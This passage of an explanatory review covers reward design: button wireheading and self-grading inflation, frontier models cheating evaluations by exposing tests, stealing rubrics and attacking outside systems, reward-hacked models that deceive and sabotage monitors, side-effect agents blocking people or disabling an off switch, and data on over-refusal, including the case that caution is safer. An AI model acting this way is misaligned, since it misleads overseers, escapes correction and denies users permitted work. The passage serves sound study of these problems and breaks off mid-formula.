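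In the example of the cleaning robot, seizing the register gave the highest return, but Metoyer's agents could have earned more by solving the task. An episode that ends without a solution earns no task reward, so its total return cannot exceed the homeostatic cap of 0.75. An agent that presses the button once and then walks to the goal gets both rewards. On a typical DoorKey layout, the shortest solution takes 17 steps, which gives a task reward of about 0.82 after discounting, in addition to about 0.75 from the button.

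Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task by finding the shortest solution, replaying it in the real environment and adding one or two presses where they helped. The best of these paths returned at least 1.462 on every layout. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents on the same layouts, their typical return was about 0.7, less than half as much, so they were bad at maximising the reward they were trained on.

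The failure therefore comes from how the agents learn. An ideal agent would use the button once or twice, a harmless form of wireheading, and then go on to the goal. In a simplified version of DoorKey small enough to solve exactly, access to the button raised the best possible return by only 0.012 at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one. A designer who checked only the optimal policy would have judged this reward safe.

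Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An untrained agent acts almost at random, so it presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and already earns it most of the 0.75. The presses bring frequent small rewards and penalties, whereas the reward for reaching the goal is rare. When PPO normalises a batch, the small rewards may set the scale and give the occasional success too little weight.

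The training logs fit this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal by chance at least once, typically after about 27,000 of their two million steps. Of the 77 that reached it but still failed in the end, only 7 had begun to learn the task before they got worse. So most of the agents never learned the task, rather than learning it and then abandoning it for the button.

But the explanation does not cover the agents that failed without normalisation. PPO also failed there in all 20 runs with the task reward alone, so those runs can't show whether normalisation is the cause.

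The reward rule suggests that lost guidance also contributes. Without the button, picking up the key earns a reward of at least 0.25, which guides a beginner towards the door. Just after a press, the same pickup earns almost no reward because the need is already met. But lost guidance cannot explain everything. With normalisation on, 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey with the task reward alone and no guidance, compared with 1 of 20 that had both the homeostatic reward and the button.

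### Charging for each press

A large enough penalty for pressing the button got agents to solve the task. Metoyer applied a fixed penalty per press in DoorKey, with slow need growth and normalisation on. One agent in 20 solved the puzzle with no penalty, 3 in 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with penalties of 0.1 and 1.

The size of the effect makes sense for an agent that begins by acting at random. Its 91 presses lose it about 0.9 per episode at a penalty of 0.01 per press and about 9 at 0.1, far more than it could earn in any other way, so training drives the pressing down early. In the simplified puzzle, the best policy doesn't press the button once the penalty is more than about 0.011. Metoyer didn't try any penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so PPO could recover at a penalty close to 0.011 or well above it.

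The recovery was partial. Averaged over all of training, the success rate was 0.60 with a penalty of 0.1, against 0.90 for agents without the button, and 7 of the 20 agents still pressed the button at least once per episode. The recovery still surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that only 3 of 20 agents would solve the task with that penalty. To use the same remedy elsewhere, a designer has to detect every act of tampering and penalize it through a channel that the agent cannot alter. Metoyer's program could do both because the tampering was a single named action.

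### Refilling needs and farming

The experiments did not support another of Metoyer's predictions, that needs that build up again would speed the agent up, much as returning hunger makes an animal look for food. In DoorKey without the button, agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step first solved the puzzle after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with about 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew back. A growth rate of 1/640 gave the fastest learning, at about 222,000 steps, but the results did not fit the order Metoyer had predicted. Metoyer attributes the benefit of the homeostatic reward to the one-off rewards it gives for the key and the door. When only the need for new views remained, a simple bonus for unfamiliar views worked better than the homeostatic reward.

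Faster need growth made farming more common, at least in DoorKey. The faster the need to pick something up returns, the sooner an agent benefits from dropping the key and picking it up again. With normalisation on and no button, the number of agents that farmed rose from 0 of 20 at a growth rate of 1/160 to 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30.

Farming was also a poor way to earn reward. While an agent juggled the key, its other two needs rose almost to their maximum. At a growth rate of 1/20, the farming agents averaged a discounted return of −0.94, well below what they would have earned by solving the puzzle.

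Metoyer predicted that about 12 of 20 agents would farm in KeyCorridor at that rate, but none did by the end of training. Early on, the typical agent there picked up the key as many as 28 times in an episode, but it later stopped and solved the task. Normalisation also mattered, since without it no agent with the homeostatic reward farmed in DoorKey at any growth rate Metoyer tried. With an uncapped bonus for each pickup, however, all 20 agents farmed even without normalisation, at about 297 pickups per episode.

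These results come from a single-author preprint that tested one learning algorithm on two small puzzles. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of training and grouped them into 23 hypotheses. The results did not support 9 of them, including a formula for predicting how many agents would farm. Another unsupported hypothesis was that agents farm because they have not yet found the goal. When Metoyer started agents in the goal room early in training, 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise.

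The evidence for the collapse with the button is much stronger, since it appeared in every setting and the differences are large. Its cause is less certain, because Metoyer used almost the same PPO settings throughout, including the one that encourages varied choices, which matters for agents that stay close to random. The comparison with the best policy came after the experiments, and Metoyer had no outside proof of when the earlier predictions were written.

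A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), addressed that last weakness by publishing its plan in a public, timestamped repository before the search began. Instead of designing a homeostatic reward by hand, Metoyer used a program to search for one. It tried 240 candidates, which differed in how much they rewarded new views, pickups, drops and working a door, and scored each by how well agents learned two tasks with it. One of the winning rewards also helped agents on a third task that the search had never used. But when Metoyer added a free reset button to DoorKey, the average success rate over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below that of agents with the task reward alone. The search had never included a button, so it could not select for rewards that would withstand one.

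### Language models that grade themselves

Language models are a more practical case, because developers increasingly use a model's own judgements to train it. If a model's ratings of its own work determine its reward, it can get more reward by rating that work more highly.

Africa and Ting start with a short proof that extends the argument about the chess program to many steps. If tampering always brings the maximum reward of 1 and honest work brings at most r, tampering is better by at least 1 − r at every step, whatever the discount factor, because the agent can still tamper later in either case. A model that grades itself from 0 to 1 tampers by writing any answer and giving it a 1.

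They then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. A program marked the summaries by how much of their wording overlapped with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

- In *Control*, the model only answered, and its reward was the external mark.
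- In *Honest*, the model answered and then graded itself, but its reward was still the external mark.
- In *Selfgrade*, the model answered and graded itself, and the grade was its reward.

*Honest* and *Selfgrade* used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from what the grade was worth.

On summaries, Llama's reward in *Selfgrade* soon rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In *Control*, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as average self-grade minus average accuracy. Inflation on summaries reached about 0.92 in *Selfgrade* and about 0.55 in *Honest*, where an inflated grade earned nothing. More than half of the inflation in *Selfgrade* was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the other 0.37 or so came from the reward. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation was about 0.20 in *Selfgrade*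 and close to zero or negative in *Honest*.

The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret. In *Selfgrade*, a correct answer earned no more than a wrong one, so training would not have improved the answers, and low accuracy is unsurprising. Yet Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while it inflated its grades. Inflating a grade doesn't interfere with answering, so a model that can already do arithmetic can keep getting answers right. Metoyer's agents had a harder choice because every press used up a step, and they failed at the task even though they could still earn reward for it.

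Both experiments show wireheading in the strict sense, since the agents changed what the reward function read. The agents did not need to understand reward or want it. When Llama happened to give itself a high grade, the reward came out above average, and the policy-gradient update made high grades more likely. This result follows from Alex Turner's argument that training strengthens whatever preceded reward. The grade and the button were available from the start, unlike the cleaning robot's distant register, so the experiments did not test whether an agent would look for a register it had never used, as Michael Cohen expects advanced agents to do.

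### Cheating by frontier models

Some evidence suggests that models can progress from other exploits to reward tampering. According to Metoyer's summary of *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues found that language models trained in environments they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward.

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic studied a related spread of bad behaviour, using the kind of reinforcement learning it uses to build its products. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, to disrupt the systems that monitored them and to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

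"Inoculation prompting" worked better. During training, developers tell the model that reward hacking is allowed, so a model that hacks is following instructions and does not learn to defy them. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why this works, that later research found gaps in it, and that Anthropic's researchers recommend it only alongside other defences. The method limits what else the model learns from hacking, but it does not stop the hacking itself.

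The most capable models now cheat often enough to spoil the tests of their ability. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

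METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes attempts with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, and that OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication.

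Other evaluations in 2026 found similar behaviour. Rogero reports that in one set of METR's programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of attempts, using various elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric. When testers block one route, models often look for another. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked outside computer systems, apparently to cheat on their tests. Two studies that Rogero reviews found that more capable models generally cheat more, each with one family of models as an exception, but a third found the opposite.

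Little of this is wireheading in the strict sense. A model that finds the expected answer and submits it is reward hacking, but the scoring program still works as written and rightly marks the answer correct. A model that rewrites the tests so every submission passes has tampered with the measurement. Breaking into another computer could be part of either, depending on whether the model reads the answers there or changes the score. An evaluation score isn't a reward unless someone trains the model on it. Evaluations can show habits a model has picked up, but they can't show that it is seeking reward.

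During training, a successful cheat brings reward, and the update then makes cheating more likely. Turner and Cohen disagree about what the model learns to pursue as a result, and an experiment that Rogero describes tests this more directly. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, fine-tuned OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to hold certain beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, the model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its training progressed. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model that aims at its score, although satisfying a grader is different from taking control of it.

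## Why an agent rewarded only for safety tends to do nothing

The delivery robot with a safety-only objective stays in its depot however small the risk of going out. Suppose harming someone costs it 100 and every delivery it attempts carries a 0.1 per cent chance of harm. An attempt is then worth

0.001 × (−100) = −0.1

Staying in the depot is worth 0, which is better than making an attempt. Neither safer brakes nor a smaller penalty changes this. Even if the brakes cut the chance of harm to one in a million, an attempt is worth −0.0001, which is still less than 0. The reward function penalizes harm but gives nothing for success, so the robot can avoid any penalty by standing still and has no reason to move.

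Now suppose the designer adds a reward v for each finished delivery. If nearly every attempt succeeds, an attempt is worth about v − 0.1, so the robot starts working once v exceeds 0.1. Rewarding the task therefore prevents this form of stagnation, provided the reward outweighs the expected harm. The designer doesn't have to reward growth, since the robot can earn the same v for its thousandth parcel as for its first.

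The size of v also affects how carefully the robot works. Suppose it can drive slowly, which takes two steps per delivery instead of one and cuts the chance of harm to 0.01 per cent. Slow driving earns (v − 0.01)/2 per step and fast driving earns v − 0.1. The robot stays in the depot if v is below 0.01, drives slowly if v is between 0.01 and 0.19, and drives fast if v is higher. A designer who raises v to get an idle robot moving can easily raise it past 0.19 and make the robot drive recklessly.

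The robot stays in the depot only because it loses no reward by staying there. If the reward function subtracted 100 for every accident in the street, whoever caused it, the robot might get a higher reward by going out and blocking the traffic. A safety-only objective can therefore lead to interference as well as inaction, depending on what the designer counts as harm.

### Penalties for side effects

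Nobody can list every harm a robot might do, so some researchers penalise unnecessary change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give two examples of irreversible change. An agent that crosses a room by the shortest path breaks a vase, which it could have walked around. An agent that makes an omelette breaks eggs, which it can't avoid. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the task reward instead:

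total reward = r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the task reward, and d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state s′. The weight β sets how much that distance matters. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the agent would save by breaking the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

A simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But one irreversible act makes return impossible and brings the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which averages the loss over all possible states x:

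d(s, s′) = average over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. Suppose the agent can occupy ten positions in a room with two vases, each either whole or broken, so the room has 40 possible states. Breaking one vase puts 20 states permanently out of reach, which gives a penalty of 0.5 if R ignores travel time. Breaking the second raises the penalty to 0.75.

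Attainable utility preservation works with goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its task. (Turner is the researcher who later argued that training doesn't generally make reward an agent's goal.) Before each action, the agent compares how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal afterwards with how well it could pursue that goal if it did nothing for a step:

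penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ is the best return the agent could still get under auxiliary reward i. The agent divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight λ and subtracts it from the task reward. Breaking a factory machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the correct goal that the designers failed to write down. The auxiliary goals can be random, and five were enough in Turner and colleagues' small test worlds.

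Setting the penalty weight λ too high brings the inaction back. Reaching the goal in these worlds earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for reaching the goal is therefore exactly λ, which leaves a net reward of 1 − λ. This is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67, but −0.2 at a λ of 1.2. Turner and colleagues found that agents with λ above 1 never finished the task, even though they were rewarded for it.

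They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which is safer than starting low and raising it after an accident. A later method, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), adjusts λ while the agent is running, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

### The sushi on the conveyor belt

A penalty for change also needs a baseline. The obvious choice is the state of the world when the agent started, but the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent.

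Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's actions, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square closer to a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there by either of two equally long routes, one of which knocks the sushi off the belt.

Once the person has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. A penalty based on the starting state counts that loss against the agent even though the person caused it, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the sushi away before the person eats it.

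The researchers trained agents by Q-learning and scored them from 0, for taking the sushi, to 1, for leaving it alone. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8, since they had no reason to prefer either route. Agents trained with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state. The researchers tried eight values of the penalty weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and reported the best result. No positive weight could have helped much, because both routes earn the same task reward, so even a tiny penalty is enough to make the agent take the sushi.

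The simpler penalty, for how hard it was to return to the starting state, didn't cause this behaviour, but only because the agent could not return whatever it did. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum and didn't affect which route the agent chose.

When Turner and colleagues measured change from the starting state, their agent interfered in the same way, blocking a pallet that was moving towards a person. A more capable agent with this baseline might try to stop many other changes that people want, perhaps including changes in their own values.

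A better baseline for the sushi example is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for it. But this baseline creates another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another simulation, the agent gets a reward of 50 for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a change from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. The agent takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it falls and breaks.

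The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems. At each step, it compares the result of the agent's last action with the result of doing nothing at that step. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase, at the step when it moves it, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. To catch delayed effects, such as putting a vase on a belt that will break it later, the program also simulates what would follow from each of the two states if the agent then did nothing.

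With the version of relative reachability that gives less credit for states that take longer to reach, the results were:

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes it away | rescues it |
| Inaction since the start | leaves it alone | rescues it, then puts it back |
| Inaction at the last step | leaves it alone | rescues it |

The designer must also decide whether to penalise gains as well as losses. In a test with an off switch, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch to avoid shutdown when the baseline was inaction since the start. Agents penalised for gains too did not disable it. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also makes it harder for an agent to improve things. A robot that made a factory more productive would be penalised as if it had done damage, though the task reward could make up for the penalty.

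Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline either. A self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so with this baseline it isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but someone would have to define the equivalent for every task. These experiments also used tiny grid worlds. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical in anything larger.

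### Agents that plan for the worst

Another way to make an agent cautious is to have it assume the worst about anything it doesn't understand. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that holds many possible models of the world and gives each a probability based on what it has seen. The agent ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps just enough to cover a fraction β of the total probability. Here β measures pessimism and is not a penalty weight. The agent then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across the models it kept.

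For example, a robot might know a corridor worth 0.6 and see a shortcut it has never tried. It assigns 97 per cent probability to a model in which the shortcut is worth 0.9 and 3 per cent to one in which it is worth 0. An ordinary agent averages these to 0.873 and takes the shortcut. An agent with β = 0.95 also takes it, because the first model alone covers more than 95 per cent of the probability. An agent with β = 0.98 has to include the second model, so it values the shortcut at 0 and keeps to the corridor.

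Such an agent would learn little by itself, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or an existing policy known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor choose the action when it estimates that the mentor might do sufficiently better, or when all its own plans have a worst case of 0. This keeps the agent from freezing when all its options look dangerous.

The pessimistic agent, which can ask a mentor for help, has three proven properties. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The probability that it asks for help falls towards 0. And for a wide class of events that have never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause one. The event could be a catastrophe that nobody has thought to define.

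The proof of the third result uses a model that matches the real world until the event E occurs and gives a reward of 0 for ever afterwards. As long as E has never happened, no observation counts against this model any more than against the truth. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the model on its list, any plan that causes E has a worst case of 0. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor. With w for the probability that the agent initially gave to this model, the chance that the agent respects the precedent is at least

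1 − (1 − β)/w

If w is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. A long initial period in which the mentor makes every decision can raise the relevant probability, which reduces the pessimism needed.

These results assume that the true world is among the agent's models and that the true reward is always above a small positive minimum. The guarantee against catastrophe also requires a mentor who won't cause one and models that can represent it. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent takes to match its mentor, and no practical algorithm except for very simple sets of models. They also mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

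The agent still maximises reward and can outperform its mentor, so safety isn't its only objective. If the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin and one yields twice as much reward as the other, the agent learns to favour the better one. A cautious agent can still act if it has a task reward and a mentor who can show it what is safe.

### Exploration and survival

A pessimistic agent may pass up a good shortcut forever because it never tests it. An agent that tests everything risks being destroyed or incapacitated. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) contains a theorem about this risk.

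The theorem concerns agents with a guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality. In any environment that a computer could simulate, such an agent must eventually perform as well as possible from the situation it has reached. The guarantee allows mistakes along the way, even irreversible ones, so an agent that falls into a pit it can't escape only has to do as well as possible inside the pit.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to near-maximal rewards forever. Under these conditions, for any event, either the event will happen or the agent will permanently lose any recurring opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can't even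 harm itself has lost most of its ability to act.

The proof shows that the agent has to try everything over and over. Suppose it has pressed a strange button 50 times without result and decides never to press it again. In some possible world identical to ours so far, the 51st press brings maximal reward forever. An agent that must become optimal in every computable world can't ignore that one. The same reasoning applies after any number of presses, and to every other action or sequence of actions.

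Some of those actions are dangerous. If each trial carries a one in 1,000 chance of destruction, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 trials and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Its chance of survival approaches 0 as the number of trials grows. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't test it, accepting that he might be missing something wonderful.

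Many results in reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming an ergodic environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. A video game that restarts after each loss is close to this, but driving on a road isn't, because a crash can do permanent harm.

The theorem applies only to agents that must do well in all computable worlds, so an agent can avoid the result by giving up that guarantee. A Bayesian agent, which weighs possibilities by their probability, may give it up on its own. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 at first and may start to give 1 at some unknown time, or may never do so. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets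 nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward is less than 1 per cent. Further tests are then worth less than the 0.5 the agent would give up, so it stops exploring.

Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour. The agent might never find a better action than the ones it knows, but it has a task reward and a good reason to stop exploring. They also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and relies on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, but it isn't guaranteed to become optimal, because it may never discover something the mentor wouldn't try.

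### Chatbots that refuse

For a language model, the closest equivalent to staying in the depot is refusing to answer. Developers first encountered this problem at scale when they trained chatbots on human ratings. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a chatbot trained on two sets of human preferences, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Its developers found that the two often conflicted.

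A later paper in the same line of work, *Constitutional AI* (2022), reports that this chatbot often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. It did this because the people who rated its answers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The training also rewarded helpfulness, so safety wasn't the only objective, but on those requests the safest-looking reply scored well. The paper's remedy was to train a model that engages with such requests and explains its objections.

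OpenAI built a similar idea into the reward for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the earlier approach as teaching a model to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The wording of a request could therefore matter more than its content. For example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused to give the same information when the question sounded more suspicious.

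Under the new method, called safe-completion, one score s measures how safe the reply is and another, h, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward for a reply is

reward = h × s

A flat refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A dangerous answer with s = 0 earns no reward, however helpful it is. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might have s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. Helpfulness includes suggesting safe alternatives, so the model can earn a good reward even when it has to refuse the request.

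The formula doesn't always favor the safest answer. A more detailed answer with s = 0.7 and h = 0.9 would earn 0.63, slightly more than the fully safe answer. The result therefore depends heavily on how harshly the grader marks small violations.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged the safe-completion model safe in 90 per cent of cases and the refusal-trained model safe in 87 per cent. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent. An automatic grader rated the safe-completion model slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity, although its failures tended to be less severe. These are a company's tests of its own method, but the controlled comparison is good evidence that rewarding helpfulness can reduce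 refusals without making a model less safe overall. The reward is for the quality of each reply rather than improvement over the last one, so it isn't a growth reward.

Other developers have moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that trains models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives instead of simply refusing. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that too much caution is as real a risk as harm. They still rank safety, in the sense of not undermining human oversight, above helpfulness when the two conflict. The document states Anthropic's intentions and warns that the models may not always behave accordingly.

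### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, now seems uncommon on everyday requests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The open-weight model Beam refused 2.3 per cent of the prompts, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3 per cent. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so the rates of over-refusal are probably lower.

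Older tests of over-refusal consist of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran several of these tests on six current models and found that the classic ones no longer distinguish well between models, because the models refuse so few of the questions. Refusals were also partly random. When Jordan repeated refused requests, leaving out the clearly harmful ones, each model answered some of them on one attempt and refused them on another.

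Over-refusal is much more common in specialist work close to a dangerous subject. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screening exercise, models examined 100 harmless items and 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 37 of the harmless items and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. The Beam report also found that Beam was less willing to answer harmless requests that touched on a dangerous subject.

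Some refusals come from filters outside the model. On *EnigmaForge* (2026), a set of puzzles hidden in stories, a content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1 on the 14 that got through, so it was able to do the task. No filter blocked any attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well 20 models can simulate environments in text, recorded 3,696 refusals, all from four Claude models. Some came from Anthropic's cybersecurity filters, which the company sets with a safety margin, so they can also block harmless work.

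This kind of filter is a separate program, so improving the model's reward wouldn't unblock the requests. The company would have to change the filter or the amount of risk it accepts. None of these figures is a general rate of over-refusal, because they come from very different prompts, some of which describe tasks that few users would set.

### The case for caution

People can often correct inaction later, an advantage that a count of unfinished tasks leaves out. Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a process in which designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does and then revise the function. An idle robot can start work after the revision, but a better reward function won't restore an expensive machine that the robot has already broken. Askell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI as a whole, writing that humanity doesn't need to get everything right but must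 avoid "irrecoverable mistakes".

Suppose v is 1 for the delivery robot. An attempt is then worth 0.9 if the right penalty for harm is 100, but −9 if the designer underestimated the harm and the penalty should be 10,000. Waiting for someone to check loses 0.9 per attempt in the first case and avoids a loss of 9 in the second. The robot should wait if the chance of such a mistake is above about 9 per cent and a check will come soon.

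But the harm from waiting can't always be undone. A medical system that withholds a warning may let a patient die, and a self-driving car can't safely stop steering. The argument also depends on somebody noticing that the agent is idle and fixing it. Users who meet a needless refusal may go elsewhere, and the developer may never learn what work went undone.

Few real systems have a safety-only objective. The evasive chatbot of 2022 learned from ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-5's training rewarded both. The agents with side-effect penalties also had task rewards, and stopped doing their tasks only when the penalty outweighed those rewards. Designers mostly have to decide how to weigh finishing a task against the risk of harm, and they can give either too much weight.

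## Stagnation of a whole society, and growth proposed as the goal

Even a hard-working AI could contribute to societal stagnation. Writers who fear this give different reasons, not all of which support making growth the goal.

### What a society might lose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential risk, alongside extinction. By permanent stagnation he means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. This could happen if civilisation collapses and never recovers, or if technology stops advancing.

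By this definition, a society cared for by an extremely capable AI might not be stagnating at all, since it could have every possible technology. Bostrom has a separate category for a civilisation that matures in a badly and permanently flawed way. The people in such a civilisation could have stopped developing even though its machines had not, and most fears about AI and societal stagnation are about this outcome.

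Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2009 that a single missing value could bring about such a future. His essay *Value is Fragile* claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its goals inherit human morality reliably and in detail. In one example, about boredom, an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might search for the best possible experience and then spend all its remaining resources repeating it.

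Suppose the best experience is worth 10 and there are 1,000 others worth 9 each. With time for 1,001 experiences, repeating the best one scores 10,010 and having each of them once scores 9,010, so an AI without boredom chooses repetition. If each repeat is worth half as much as the one before, repeating the best experience can never score more than 20 in total, so having each experience once scores far higher.

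A designer who wants an agent to value variety for its own sake has to include variety in its goal. Critics reply that any competent agent will develop something like boredom, because trying new things is how it finds better methods. But this explains exploration only as a means to something else. A gold-mining machine would look for new seams and better drills, but it would keep pursuing gold. It would also stop exploring once that no longer helped it get more gold, like the Bayesian agent that stopped testing an unrewarding action.

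Yudkowsky's argument doesn't support making growth the only goal, however. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he lists sympathy and consciousness, along with boredom, as qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. An AI that valued only novelty could fill the future with endlessly varied events that nobody experiences.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a broader case in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*. He treats the expected value of the future as a product:

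V = S × F

S is the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless. F is the value of the future if humanity does get through, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. In his example, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, so V is 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.02 to V, whereas achieving the best feasible future after survival would add 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

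The comparison depends heavily on the guesses for S and F. With S at 0.2 and F at 0.5, guaranteeing survival would add 0.4 and perfecting the future only 0.1. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely. He also says its weakest point is whether anyone can do much to raise F.

A contented society that had stopped learning could have a high S and a low F. But F measures how good the future is, not how fast it improves, so growth gets no special credit in the model. MacAskill recommends "viatopia", a society with little existential risk that keeps many futures open, lets different moral views flourish and makes its major decisions thoughtfully. He is wary of plans based on a narrow ideal because some utopian movements of the twentieth century did enormous harm.

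### Beliefs that circulate between people and models

None of this shows that AI is making societies stagnate. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied one way it could happen. A language model learns opinions from people, repeats them to its users, and later learns from the users it has influenced. They suspect that this loop locks in existing beliefs, so that alternatives dwindle and contrary evidence has little effect.

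Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, who all want to know the same number, such as the depth of a lake. At each step, every person takes a noisy measurement and combines her own measurements with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines everybody's estimates. Each person treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own, although it already includes hers, so she counts her own evidence twice.

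Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. If the AI becomes one unit more confident, each person becomes λ₂ units more confident, and the AI then gains λ₁λ₂ units from each of the N − 1 people. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies confidence by

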